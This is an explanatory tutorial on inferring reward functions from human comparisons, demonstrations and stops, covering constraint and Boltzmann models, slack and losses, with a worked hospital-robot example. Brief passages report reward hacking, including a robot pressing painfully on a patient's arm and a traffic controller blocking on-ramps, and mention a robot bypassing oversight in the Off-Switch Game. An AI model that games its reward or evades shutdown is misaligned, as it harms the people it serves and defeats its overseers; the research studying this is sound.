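# Inferring reward functions from noisy human choices: Boltzmann models, constraint models and the effect of the loss

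## How a choice becomes evidence about a reward function

Reward inference uses a person's choices to work out what that person wants a machine to do. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as possible. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and an engineer usually writes it. In reward inference, a person instead compares two behaviours, demonstrates one or interrupts one, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain what the person did.

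People choose inconsistently, and many reward functions can explain the same choices. The inferred reward function therefore depends on the assumed model of human choice and on how heavily the loss penalises reward functions for the choices they explain badly.

### Rewards, returns and features

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At every step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. In the notation of Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward function R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_H), and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones possibly discounted:

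R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … + γ^(H−1) R(s_(H−1), a_(H−1))

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Three steps with a reward of 1 each have a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 if γ is 0.9, and 3 if γ is 1.

People usually judge whole trajectories rather than single steps. For example, someone who watches a delivery robot cross a building forms an opinion about the trip. "The reward of a behaviour" will therefore mean the trajectory's return, a single number that is higher when the behaviour is better by the person's own standard.

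A reward function can be anything from a short formula to a neural network, but much of the theory uses linear ones. The designer describes each trajectory by a few measured quantities, its features x₁, …, xₙ, and the reward is their weighted sum, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, give examples from driving. The feature for saving time is trip duration in seconds, for saving money it is trip cost in dollars, and for avoiding collisions it is peak acceleration or jerk. The weights set the trade-offs, such as how many seconds a dollar is worth.

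A reward that is linear in its features can still be a complicated function of the trajectory, because a feature can be nonlinear, such as the square of the speed. The list of features restricts the reward more than linearity does. If the list omits noise, no choice of weights can express a dislike of noise, unless a listed feature rises and falls with it.

The feature difference between two options is the first option's features minus the second's. With a linear reward, the weighted sum of these differences is the reward gap, z, which is positive when the first option is better. Anything the two options have in common cancels out.

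### Why people infer rewards

The alternative to inferring a reward function from choices is to write one directly, but a written reward function can reward bad behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model drafts reward code, trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on it, and revises the code based on the result. The paper also examines how policies behave when they score highly on the benchmarks' own reward functions. One robot scored well on a task to scratch a patient's itch, even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. On a humanoid benchmark for walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies exceeded 75% of the benchmark's reward, and raters judged all 9 unnatural.

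To rule out the possibility that the training algorithm had simply stumbled on odd solutions, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable reward. Only two people, both authors, did the rating, but rocking in place is easy to distinguish from walking.

A reward function often goes wrong because it rewards a stand-in for the real goal. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of a traffic controller whose reward is the mean velocity of the cars. Mean velocity stops being a fair measure of traffic flow when cars block the on-ramps to keep the highway fast. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe driving as a task where it is hard to specify exactly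 how to trade off different goals. A passenger who cannot say how much speed they would give up for more comfort can still say which of two rides was better.

Demonstrations also avoid the need to write a reward function, but they require somebody who can do the task well, whereas a comparison requires only somebody who can judge the options. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that an algorithm that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

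Answers from people cost money, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the hand-written reward and learn only a correction to it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) also warn in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that an algorithm with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### Options and grounding

Jeon, Milli and Dragan also gave the most general account of what such a model has to contain. They treat each piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, one that is approximately the best by the person's own reward function. The set may be explicit, as when an experimenter shows the person two videos, or implicit, as when the person acts but could have done something else. A grounding function then maps each option to robot behaviour. This mapping is necessary because a reward function assigns numbers to trajectories,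 and much human behaviour, such as pressing a button, is not a trajectory. A button press has a reward only once somebody specifies what the robot does after it.

In a comparison, the simplest case, the options are the two trajectories shown, and the grounding function returns each one unchanged. A comparison gives only narrow evidence, however. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world that contains a rug and a goal, where the reward has one weight for going on the rug, one for getting it dirty and one for reaching the goal. A person prefers a path around the rug to a path across it. This choice is evidence against rewards that favour walking on the rug, but it gives no information about the weight on the goal, because both paths end there.

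When the person demonstrates a path, the grounding function again returns the trajectory unchanged, but the options are now all the trajectories the person could have produced. One demonstration around the rug is evidence that the person prefers that path to every path that crosses the rug, grazes its edge or stops short of the goal, so it narrows the plausible values of all three weights.

The extra information depends on the assumption that the demonstrator was choosing among those options, which nobody showed her. That assumption can be wrong, and *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies the ways the set a robot assumes can differ from the set the human really had. Suppose a courier demonstrates the long way round because she has never heard of the service lift. An algorithm that counts the lift among her options will conclude that she dislikes the lift, or something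 associated with it.

Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as evidence about reward by comparing it with the person's only other option, leaving the robot alone. Leaving it alone grounds to the trajectory the robot was already following. Pressing the off button at time t grounds to the same trajectory up to t, after which the robot stays where it is. Because the two trajectories agree up to t, pressing the button amounts to choosing to have the robot stay still from then on rather than continue.

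*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a one-shot version of this case, in which a robot may bypass human oversight and act at once. It shows that a robot uncertain about what the human wants has a positive incentive to let a somewhat rational human switch it off, because the human's decision carries information about the reward.

Here too the option set is a debatable assumption. A person who pressed the button might instead have pushed the robot aside or spoken to it. Jeon and colleagues accept this and suggest treating the type of feedback as a further choice, a "meta-choice", that also provides evidence about the reward function. A harder case is an employee who switches the robot off because the shift is over. Under the two-option account, her press counts as a complaint about the robot's trajectory, even though she has not judged it.

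Some options correspond to many trajectories. For example, an instruction to avoid the rug fits every path that stays off it. The grounding function therefore returns a probability distribution over those paths, which is uniform in the simplest version. The reward of the instruction is the average reward of the paths under that distribution.

### Where the idea of a noisy choice came from

Options and grounding specify what the person chose between, but not how reliably the person picks the better option. Psychologists studied that question long before robotics researchers did. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) observed that one person comparing the same two weights or handwriting specimens on different occasions gives different answers. He used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the two items lie on a scale. He assumed that the impression each item makes fluctuates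 around a typical value, so the distance between the typical values can be inferred from how often one item is ranked above the other.

A year later Zermelo, working on chess, proposed that player i beats player j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), where π is a player's strength. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the formula independently in 1952, and it now bears their names (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). In 1959 Luce derived a version for any number of options from an axiom implying that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. For pairs, Thurstone's approach and the Bradley-Terry formula usually fit data about equally well.

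In inverse reinforcement learning, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that an agent's behaviour was optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so. The two lines of research have since merged. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, use the same models of discrete choice to explain how developers train language models, treating the user's prompt as the state and the possible responses as the options.

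### Choice model, loss and selection rule

Inferring a single reward function from choices takes three decisions. Papers often combine them, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible for a result.

A choice model is an assumption about how likely the person is to pick each option, given a reward function. In the constraint model, the picked option is always at least as good as the others, so each pick gives an inequality that the reward must satisfy. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of a pick is proportional to exp(β × reward), so mistakes become rarer as the gap in reward between the options grows. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The rationality parameter β controls how strongly picks follow reward, and Jeon and colleagues obtain the constraint model by letting β go to infinity.

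The loss is the penalty that a candidate reward function incurs for each answer, as a function of the reward gap. When a choice model assigns probabilities, a natural option is the cross-entropy loss, which is minimised by the reward function that makes the actual answers most probable. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as the prevalent approach. A researcher who believes in Boltzmann choices may still prefer another loss, for instance because some of the answers look accidental. The constraint model offers even less guidance because it gives a mistaken choice zero probability, so the researcher has to decide how heavily to penalise a violated inequality. In the survey by Jeon and colleagues, most of the methods that recover a reward from comparisons use the constraint model, with various losses.

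The data, the choice model and the loss together determine which reward functions are possible. This consistent set usually has more than one member, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy, so a selection rule is used to choose from it. In the extreme case, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because every behaviour is optimal under it. Ng and Russell preferred a reward function that separates the observed behaviour as far as possible from the alternatives. Shi and Knox use a central point of the region of weights that the answers allow. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead of picking one. The Boltzmann model still needs some such rule because, as Zeng and colleagues note, there is in general no unique reward function that makes the answers most probable.

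The repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse these decisions. Suppose a hand-written reward gives 5 to a trip that the person rejected and 3 to the trip they preferred. A correction could raise the 3 to 6 or lower the 5 to 2. The reward gap is 1 either way, so the cross-entropy loss is the same. The method keeps the Bradley-Terry model and the cross-entropy loss, and adds two terms. One penalises corrections to pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. The other penalises corrections to the preferred trip in a misranked pair, so the method lowers the 5.

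They add these terms because they think hand-written rewards tend to err by overrating bad behaviour, and they fade the terms out over successive rounds in case they are wrong. They call the whole expression a loss, but by the definitions above the added terms act as a selection rule, because they determine which reward function is selected from those with identical gaps.

### The twenty answers

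A small invented data set makes it possible to watch each decision at work. A hospital has a delivery robot, and one member of staff whose standard the robot should follow. The reward of a trip is

w₁ × (time saved) + w₂ × (care taken),

with each feature on a simple numerical scale and both weights unknown. The staff member compares two pairs of trips, ten times each, on separate occasions.

| Pair | Feature difference (time saved, care taken) | Picks of the first option | Picks of the second option |
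|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 8 | 2 |
| B | (−1, 2) | 9 | 1 |

In pair A, the first trip saves two units more time than the second and takes one unit less care. The staff member picked the first trip 8 times out of 10. In pair B, the first trip saves one unit less time than the second and takes two units more care. The staff member picked the first trip 9 times out of 10. The options are explicit and each is already a trajectory, so the option set and the grounding are both known. Like Thurstone's observers, the staff member sometimes answered the same question differently.

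## The constraint model, in which each choice is an inequality

Let C be the set of options, c* the option picked and r the reward function. The constraint model then requires that

r(c*) ≥ r(c) for every option c in C.

The inequality is not strict, because a person who finds two options equally good may pick either. For a choice between two trajectories, it is r(chosen) ≥ r(alternative). The choice therefore constrains the sign of the reward difference but not its size.

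*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes this kind of feedback in terms of sets. Each answer has a feasible set, which contains the reward functions that satisfy its constraint, and several answers together leave the intersection of their feasible sets. New answers can't add reward functions to this intersection, so if one mistaken answer removes a reward function, later answers can't restore it, however many support it.

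### Half-spaces and directions

With a linear reward, the gap is a weighted sum of feature differences, so for two features the inequality is

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ ≥ 0,

where Δ is the chosen option's features minus the alternative's. Each candidate pair of weights is a point on a plane. The points where the sum is exactly zero form a straight line through the origin, perpendicular to Δ, and the inequality permits one side of that line. If w lies strictly on the permitted side, its opposite −w lies on the forbidden side, so a comparison removes exactly half the plane. With more features the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, and the permitted side is a half-space.

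Multiplying the weights by a positive number never moves them across a line through the origin, so weights of (1, 1) and (10, 10) satisfy the same inequalities. Shi and Knox therefore discard the length of w and keep only its direction, which is an angle when there are two features. In the hospital example, 0° means only time saved matters, 90° means only care matters, and 45° means the two count equally.

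In both pairs the staff member usually picked the first trip (8 and 9 times out of 10). Taking only these majority answers, the inequalities are

Pair A: 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0

Pair B: −w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0.

Neither weight can be more than twice the other, and neither can be negative. The permitted directions form a wedge from 26.6° (where w₂ is half of w₁) to 63.4° (where w₂ is twice w₁). The wedge is 36.9° wide, about a tenth of the circle.

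The same two lines divide the whole circle into four wedges, one for each combination of answers. The last column below gives the chance of each combination if the staff member had answered each question only once, using the observed frequencies as probabilities and treating the two answers as independent.

| Pick in pair A | Pick in pair B | Directions left | Width | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
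| First | First | 26.6° to 63.4° | 36.9° | 72% |
| Second | First | 63.4° to 206.6° | 143.1° | 18% |
| First | Second | −116.6° to 26.6° | 143.1° | 8% |
| Second | Second | 206.6° to 243.4° | 36.9° | 2% |

All four combinations leave a non-empty wedge, so a mistaken answer would not be detectable from the wedge. If the majority answers reflect the staff member's real standard, a single round of questions would have excluded that standard 28% of the time.

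This matters for methods that choose their questions carefully. Shi and Knox construct each new pair of hypothetical trajectories so that the cut passes through the centre of the remaining region. The number of answers they need grows as n log κ, where n is the number of features and κ rises with the precision required. With two features and cuts that halve the region exactly, ten answers would narrow the circle to an arc of about a third of a degree. Shi and Knox list it as a benefit that the answers can never conflict, because the method never repeats a question. But the method also doesn't check any answer, so after one mistake each further question divides the wrong region more finely.

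### Many cuts from one demonstration

A demonstration produces an inequality for every trajectory the person could have produced instead. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write these inequalities action by action. If the demonstrator took action a in state s, then for every other available action b,

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Here μ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent takes a in s and follows the demonstrator's policy from then on. Ten steps in a world with four actions give up to thirty inequalities, although many are duplicates or follow from the others.

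How much a demonstration reveals depends on where it starts. Brown and Niekum use a grid of six cells, some white and one grey, with a weight for each colour. One demonstration showed that neither weight was positive and that grey was no better than white, but it did not rule out that the two were equal. A single demonstration that started in the top right corner and avoided the grey cell would have left only the weights under which the demonstrator's whole policy is optimal, a set Brown and Niekum call the policy's behavioural equivalence class.

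The natural measure of what remains is volume, the share of all weights within some fixed ball or cube that satisfy every inequality. For the majority answers in the hospital example, this share is about 0.10. Brown and Niekum give two reasons to distrust volume in general. First, when there are many features, computing it exactly is intractable, and estimates from random points fail too. Second, volume can be zero while many weights are still possible, so an algorithm that stops at zero volume can stop with a great deal undetermined. Suppose a demonstrator visits the same state twice and takes two different actions, both optimal. Each action must be at least as good as the other, so the two inequalities together become an equality. With three features, the weights that satisfy this equality form a plane, which has zero volume.

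They compared an earlier algorithm, which picks demonstrations to shrink the estimated volume, with their own, which picks demonstrations until they cover all the inequalities that matter. On 20 random grid worlds with eight features, the volume algorithm stopped after 8.5 state-action pairs on average, even with ten million sample points, and policies trained on the inferred rewards took a wrong action in 18.6% of states. Their own algorithm used 17.2 pairs, and the resulting policies took a wrong action in 0.7% of states.

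### Which feedback shrinks the region most

With only two features the volume is easy to compute, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare four types of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections (where the person replaces the robot's trajectory with a better one from the same starting state) and emergency stops. A simulated teacher who knows the true weights answers every query without error, so each answer is one or more half-spaces. The volume is the share of a disk of radius one that lies inside all of them.

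With five queries of each type, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons and corrections, and emergency stops left the largest. A demonstration contrasts the best action with its alternatives in every state it passes through, while the other types each give one inequality per query.

With unlimited queries, the order changes to comparisons, which leave the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons come first. Every inequality from a demonstration has the form "this optimal trajectory is at least as good as that one from the same start". A teacher who can compare any two trajectories can supply that inequality too, so the region left by all comparisons lies inside the one left by all demonstrations. It is strictly smaller because comparisons also rank the trajectories that nobody would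 demonstrate. For example, a hospital worker who demonstrates only the best trip gives no direct information about which of two mediocre trips is worse.

The same argument applies to corrections, except that the missing inequalities are between trajectories with different starting states. Emergency stops are more restricted because the feature difference between a halted trajectory and its continuation involves only features that occur along that trajectory, while comparing different trajectories can involve others.

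The proofs assume that the weaker type of feedback lacks at least one ordering, and that the missing ordering affects a region of positive volume. Without this assumption, the regions could coincide. The assumption also excludes the tied demonstrations that Brown and Niekum worried about, since those leave no volume.

Larian and colleagues tested budgets of 1 to 20 queries, drawing 100 random sets of queries for each type and budget. Demonstrations left the smallest region on average at every budget, though comparisons came close at 15 queries and above. The theorem proves that comparisons overtake demonstrations in the limit, but the simulations only approach that reversal. The budget counts a demonstration and a comparison as one query each, although a demonstration usually takes more of a person's time.

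Volume counts every direction in weight space equally, but some directions may matter more than others for a robot's task. In a second set of grid worlds, which contained lava, Larian and colleagues drew queries at random and measured how well the resulting policies performed in unfamiliar layouts. Policies learned from emergency stops did better than those learned from comparisons. The stops clustered just before the robot entered the lava, which carried by far the largest penalty, while two randomly chosen trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched it.

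No amount or type of feedback can supply a feature difference that the environment never produces. Suppose the robot can save time in the hospital's corridors only by giving up half as much care, so that every pair of trips differs by some multiple of (2, −1). Adding any multiple of (1, 2) to the weights changes no reward gap in that building, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. In a building with a different layout, the same addition could reverse a preference. Larian and colleagues prove the general result and conclude that a teacher should spread queries over several environments.

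### What contradictory answers leave

All these results assume a person who makes no mistakes. The staff member's minority answers reverse the inequalities from the majority answers. In pair A, the 8 picks of the first trip require 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0 and the other 2 require 2w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0, so together they require w₂ = 2w₁. Pair B similarly requires w₁ = 2w₂. Only w₁ = w₂ = 0 meets both conditions, and this reward function makes every trip equally good.

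Unanimous answers to pair B would have avoided this result but produced another odd one. Pair A would still require w₂ = 2w₁, and pair B would then require both weights to be non-negative, so the twenty answers would leave only one direction, 63.4°, at the edge of the majority wedge. The 8-to-2 split in pair A would count as proof that the staff member was exactly indifferent between the two trips. This is Brown and Niekum's case of zero volume again, except that the equality comes from an error instead of a real tie.

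An obvious repair is to tolerate small violations. With a slack of ε, each answer requires only that

r(chosen) ≥ r(alternative) − ε.

If every answer has the same slack, the twenty answers together require

−ε ≤ 2w₁ − w₂ ≤ ε and −ε ≤ −w₁ + 2w₂ ≤ ε.

For ε = 0.3, the permitted region is a parallelogram with corners at (0.3, 0.3), (0.1, −0.1), (−0.3, −0.3) and (−0.1, 0.1). It is symmetric about zero, because reversing the signs of both weights only swaps the upper and lower limits. The region therefore contains both the weights (0.2, 0.2), which reward fast and careful trips, and the weights (−0.2, −0.2), which reward slow and careless ones.

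The symmetry does not depend on how the answers split. Once both answers to a question appear in the data, repeating either one only duplicates an existing inequality, so a split of seventeen to three has the same effect as ten to ten. A staff member who picked the first trip 2 times out of 10 in pair A and once in pair B would have produced the same parallelogram.

### Reward learning by linear programming

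Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, build a full method on inequalities with slack. A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves very large ones. For comparisons, their feasible set contains every reward function r with values between −1 and 1 such that

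r(rejected) − r(chosen) ≤ ε for every answer.

They present it as an alternative to fitting a Bradley-Terry model, since it requires no assumption about how often people make mistakes.

A second set, for demonstrations, contains the rewards under which the demonstrator's policy comes close to the best achievable return. Linear-programming duality makes it possible to check this without solving a planning problem for every candidate reward. The best achievable return is the optimal value of a linear program over how often a policy visits each state and action, and a companion program, the dual, gives upper bounds on it. A reward belongs to the set if some upper bound exceeds the demonstrator's return by no more than a chosen slack. All these conditions are linear, so an algorithm can search the intersection of the demonstration set and the comparison set.

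Theorem 4.1 concerns how a reward from the comparison set fares on answers outside the data. Let N be the number of answers, drawn independently from some distribution of pairs and picks. For a new answer from the same distribution, the theorem gives

P( r(rejected) − r(chosen) ≥ ε ) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ),

with probability at least 1 − δ over the original data. For δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.27 with 20 answers and 0.04 with 1,000. The proof is short. A reward in the feasible set violates none of the N inequalities by more than the slack, so its observed violation rate is zero. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials can stray from its expected value, then bounds the true rate.

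This proof doesn't cover how the theorem would be used, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a reward function fixed before the answers arrive, while the method picks one that fits those answers. If there are enormously many possible pairs and no two share a state, a reward function can satisfy every observed answer and still rank nearly every unseen pair the wrong way round. A bound that covers the whole feasible set at once would normally need an extra term that grows with the number of parameters in the reward function.

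Even with that repair, the theorem would have a second limitation, because it bounds only how often a reward contradicts new answers by at least ε. A reward can meet that bound without predicting the answers well. With any positive slack, the zero reward has a violation rate of zero, which is lower than that of most useful rewards. In the hospital example with ε = 0.3, the weights (0.2, 0.2) and (−0.2, −0.2) never violate an answer to either pair by more than 0.2, so both have a violation rate of zero. The theorem cannot distinguish them, although one agrees with the majority on both pairs and the other disagrees on both.

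Kim and colleagues describe choosing the slack as a trade-off. A large slack admits rewards that contradict the data, but a small one may leave only useless rewards or none at all. A rough idea of how noisy the person's choices are can guide the setting. Otherwise, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with a large slack and lowering it until the set of allowed rewards becomes trivial or empty.

This search has no natural stopping point for the twenty answers. Lowering ε from 0.3 to 0.03 shrinks the parallelogram to a tenth of its width and height but keeps its shape and symmetry. At ε = 0, only the zero reward is left. When ε is negative, each constraint requires the chosen option to be better by some amount, and the set is empty because no trip can be both strictly better and strictly worse than another.

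### Keeping out the zero reward

The inferred reward can be zero even without contradictions. If all twenty answers had gone with the majority, w = (0, 0) would still have satisfied every inequality, and a solver given only the constraints may return it. Kim and colleagues offer two remedies for such degenerate rewards.

One is to require a strict gap. If the chosen option must be better by at least δ, the majority answers give

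2w₁ − w₂ ≥ δ and −w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ δ.

The tip of the wedge moves from the origin to (δ, δ), so the wedge no longer includes the zero reward. Kim and colleagues did this by setting the slack to −0.01 in their comparison experiment, where the simulated person always picked the better trajectory.

If a person contradicts herself, no reward can satisfy a strict gap of the same size for every answer, as the search over ε showed. Kim and colleagues therefore also consider graded answers, in which the person reports a strength between −1 and 1 and the required gap is proportional to it. Suppose the staff member had reported a strength of 1 with each majority pick and 0.2 with each minority pick, and that the required gap equals the strength. The smallest slack that leaves any reward feasible is 0.6. The majority answers then require a gap of at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the minority answers require a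 gap of at most 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The solution is w = (0.4, 0.4), and its opposite is no longer feasible. The extra information came from the reported strengths, which plain picks do not include.

The other remedy keeps the feasible set and chooses from it the reward that most favours the demonstrator over a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. This resembles the selection rule in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose a good hospital trip saves one unit more time and takes one unit more care than a random one. Maximising w₁ + w₂ over the parallelogram with ε = 0.3 then gives the sensible answer (0.3, 0.3). But the twenty comparisons are equally consistent with (−0.3, −0.3), so whether the chosen reward favours care or punishes it depends on the assumption about random trips.

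Giving different answers different amounts of slack also breaks the symmetry. If the majority answers have no slack and the minority answers have 0.3, the parallelogram shrinks to one with corners at (0, 0), (0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.2), all within the majority wedge. This requires deciding beforehand which answers get the slack. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) make this kind of decision in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, where they declare a bound on how far from optimal each of several demonstrators may be. They prove that the feasible set never grows when a demonstrator is added, and that it strictly shrinks when the added demonstrator visits enough new state-action pairs relative to their bound.

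The true rewards are guaranteed to remain among the solutions only if the declarations allow for enough error. If an erratic demonstrator is declared nearly perfect, the method may exclude the true rewards. Degenerate solutions also remain. The 2026 method excludes the zero reward by requiring non-negative rewards that add up to one, but a reward with the same positive value everywhere still meets every constraint.

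Slack can also compensate for having too few features. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) adds a separate correction to the linear reward of each candidate response from a language model, and looks for the smallest total correction that satisfies a set of axioms for combining people's preferences. A parameter trades that total against the number of violations by the linear part alone. Those violations matter because only the linear part can score a response outside the data. In the paper's experiments, this method beat a linear Bradley-Terry fit. But correcting each trip's reward could not reconcile the staff member's answers, because the corrected rewards of two trips still have only one order.

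A method can use the 8-to-2 split only if it adds up violations across answers instead of capping each one separately. The hinge loss does this by requiring a fixed gap and penalising the total shortfall, so eight answers can outweigh two.

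## The Boltzmann model, in which larger gaps mean fewer mistakes

The Boltzmann model gives every possible answer a probability, so eight answers can outweigh two without any slack or margin. In the notation of the constraint model, the person picks option c* with probability

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β r(c*)) / Σ exp(β r(c)),

where the sum runs over every option c in C. With two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the top leaves only the reward gap z:

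P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βz)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of βz, written σ(βz). With β = 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 98% when it is 4. The log-odds of an answer are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other answer's probability. Here they equal βz, so each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds by e^β.

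Kaufmann and colleagues note that the many-option formula is also called the multinomial logit model or the Gibbs measure. The model is popular partly because the probability and its gradient both have closed forms, which makes it easy to fit.

### A person who is good enough on average

Many other curves also rise with the reward gap, so the exponential needs a justification. Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. They turn this into a condition on averages. If p(c) is the probability of picking option c, the person's expected reward falls short of the best available reward by a fixed amount ε:

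Σ p(c) r(c) = max r(c) − ε.

Many distributions meet this condition. Jeon and colleagues select the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Their reasoning is that any less even distribution would build in an extra assumption about the person. To find the maximum, attach a multiplier β to the condition on reward and a multiplier λ to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one, then set the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero:

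−log p(c) − 1 + β r(c) − λ = 0.

The logarithm of p(c) is therefore a constant plus β r(c), so p(c) is proportional to exp(β r(c)). A smaller shortfall ε requires a larger β. A shortfall equal to that of random picking gives β = 0, and a larger shortfall gives a negative β, which describes a person who tends to pick worse options.

Simon's satisficer would reject any option below the threshold, whereas the person in this derivation only has to reach it on average and sometimes picks something terrible. The derivation also treats one set of options at a time, so it does not justify using the same β for every question. Suppose the person's average reward always falls 0.2 short of the better option's. With a gap of 1, they must err 20% of the time, which requires β = 1.39. With a gap of 2, they err 10% of the time, and β is 1.10. With a gap of 0.25, they would have to pick the worse option 80%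 of the time, and β would be negative. A constant β is a separate assumption, and arguably a more sensible one than a constant shortfall.

### A person who sees rewards through noise

The other derivation follows Thurstone in assuming that a person's impression of each option fluctuates. The person always picks the option that looks best, but perceives each option's reward with a random error. Specifically, they pick the option with the largest v(c) + g(c), where v(c) = β r(c) and the errors g(c) are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution. Statisticians use this skewed distribution to model extremes such as the highest flood in a year. The probability that a draw is at most x is exp(−exp(−x)).

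Suppose option i appears to be worth t. Every other option j looks worse with probability exp(−exp(v(j) − t)), and because the errors are independent, these probabilities multiply. Multiplying by the probability density of option i's own apparent value and integrating over all t gives

P(i) = ∫ exp(v(i) − t) · exp(−S exp(−t)) dt = exp(v(i)) / S,

where S is the sum of exp(v(j)) over all options, including i. This is the Boltzmann formula again. Measured in units of reward, the error is g/β, so a high β means a clear view of the rewards.

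Conversely, McFadden showed in 1974 that the formula requires errors of this type, according to *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009). *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that the same formula can be derived from perceptual noise, from the cost of information or from axioms about choice, and treats this agreement as evidence that the formula is structurally important. The agreement makes the formula a natural default, but whether people satisfy any of these sets of assumptions is an empirical question.

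The errors can represent variation between people or within one person. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a program that recommends recipes, where the Gumbel term is each diner's personal taste. A diner with a fixed taste would give the same answer every time, so the randomness comes from not knowing which diner will turn up. The hospital's staff member changed her own answers, so her errors must be drawn again each time she chooses.

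### The two limits

As β approaches zero, every option becomes equally likely and the answers carry no information about reward. As β grows without limit, the person picks the best option with certainty. If several options tie for best, they share the probability equally, as Bierlaire shows in *Derivation of the logit model*. The limit of large β is the constraint model, so the zero reward is again the only one that fits the twenty answers.

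### Weighing rewards against each other

For any finite β, the logistic function is always positive, so an answer can make a reward function less plausible but cannot rule it out. If a mistaken answer makes a reward function less plausible, later answers can make it more plausible again.

Bayesian inference uses the Boltzmann model directly. It starts with a prior, a probability for each reward function before any answers arrive, and multiplies it by the probability of each answer under that reward function. Rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior. A reward function is ruled out only if its prior is zero.

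In the hospital example, let a = 2w₁ − w₂ be the gap in pair A and b = −w₁ + 2w₂ the gap in pair B. With β = 1, and treating the answers as independent once the weights are given, the probability of the full sequence of answers is

σ(a)⁸ σ(−a)² σ(b)⁹ σ(−b).

The weights (1, 1) favour fast and careful trips and make both gaps 1, while (−1, −1) favour slow and careless trips and make both gaps −1. Each of the 17 majority answers multiplies the odds in favour of (1, 1) by e, and each of the 3 minority answers divides them by e, for a net factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. With equal slack on every answer, the constraint model could not distinguish these two reward functions.

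Maximum likelihood skips the prior and looks for the weights that make the answers most probable, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss. Here there are two unknown weights and two observed frequencies, so the best fit can match both frequencies exactly. A frequency of 8 in 10 corresponds to log-odds of ln(8/2) = 1.386, and 9 in 10 to ln(9/1) = 2.197. Setting

2w₁ − w₂ = 1.386

−w₁ + 2w₂ = 2.197

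gives w ≈ (1.657, 1.927). Where the majority inequalities left a whole wedge of directions, maximum likelihood returns one point, at an angle of 49.3°. The zero reward no longer needs special treatment, since the fitted weights make the answers about 270 times as probable as it does.

A single point suggests more precision than twenty answers can provide. The standard error of log-odds is roughly the square root of 1/k + 1/m, where k and m are the numbers of picks on each side. That is 0.79 for pair A and 1.05 for pair B, and the approximate 95% intervals are:

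| Pair | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.386 | −0.16 to 2.94 |
| B | 2.197 | 0.13 to 4.26 |

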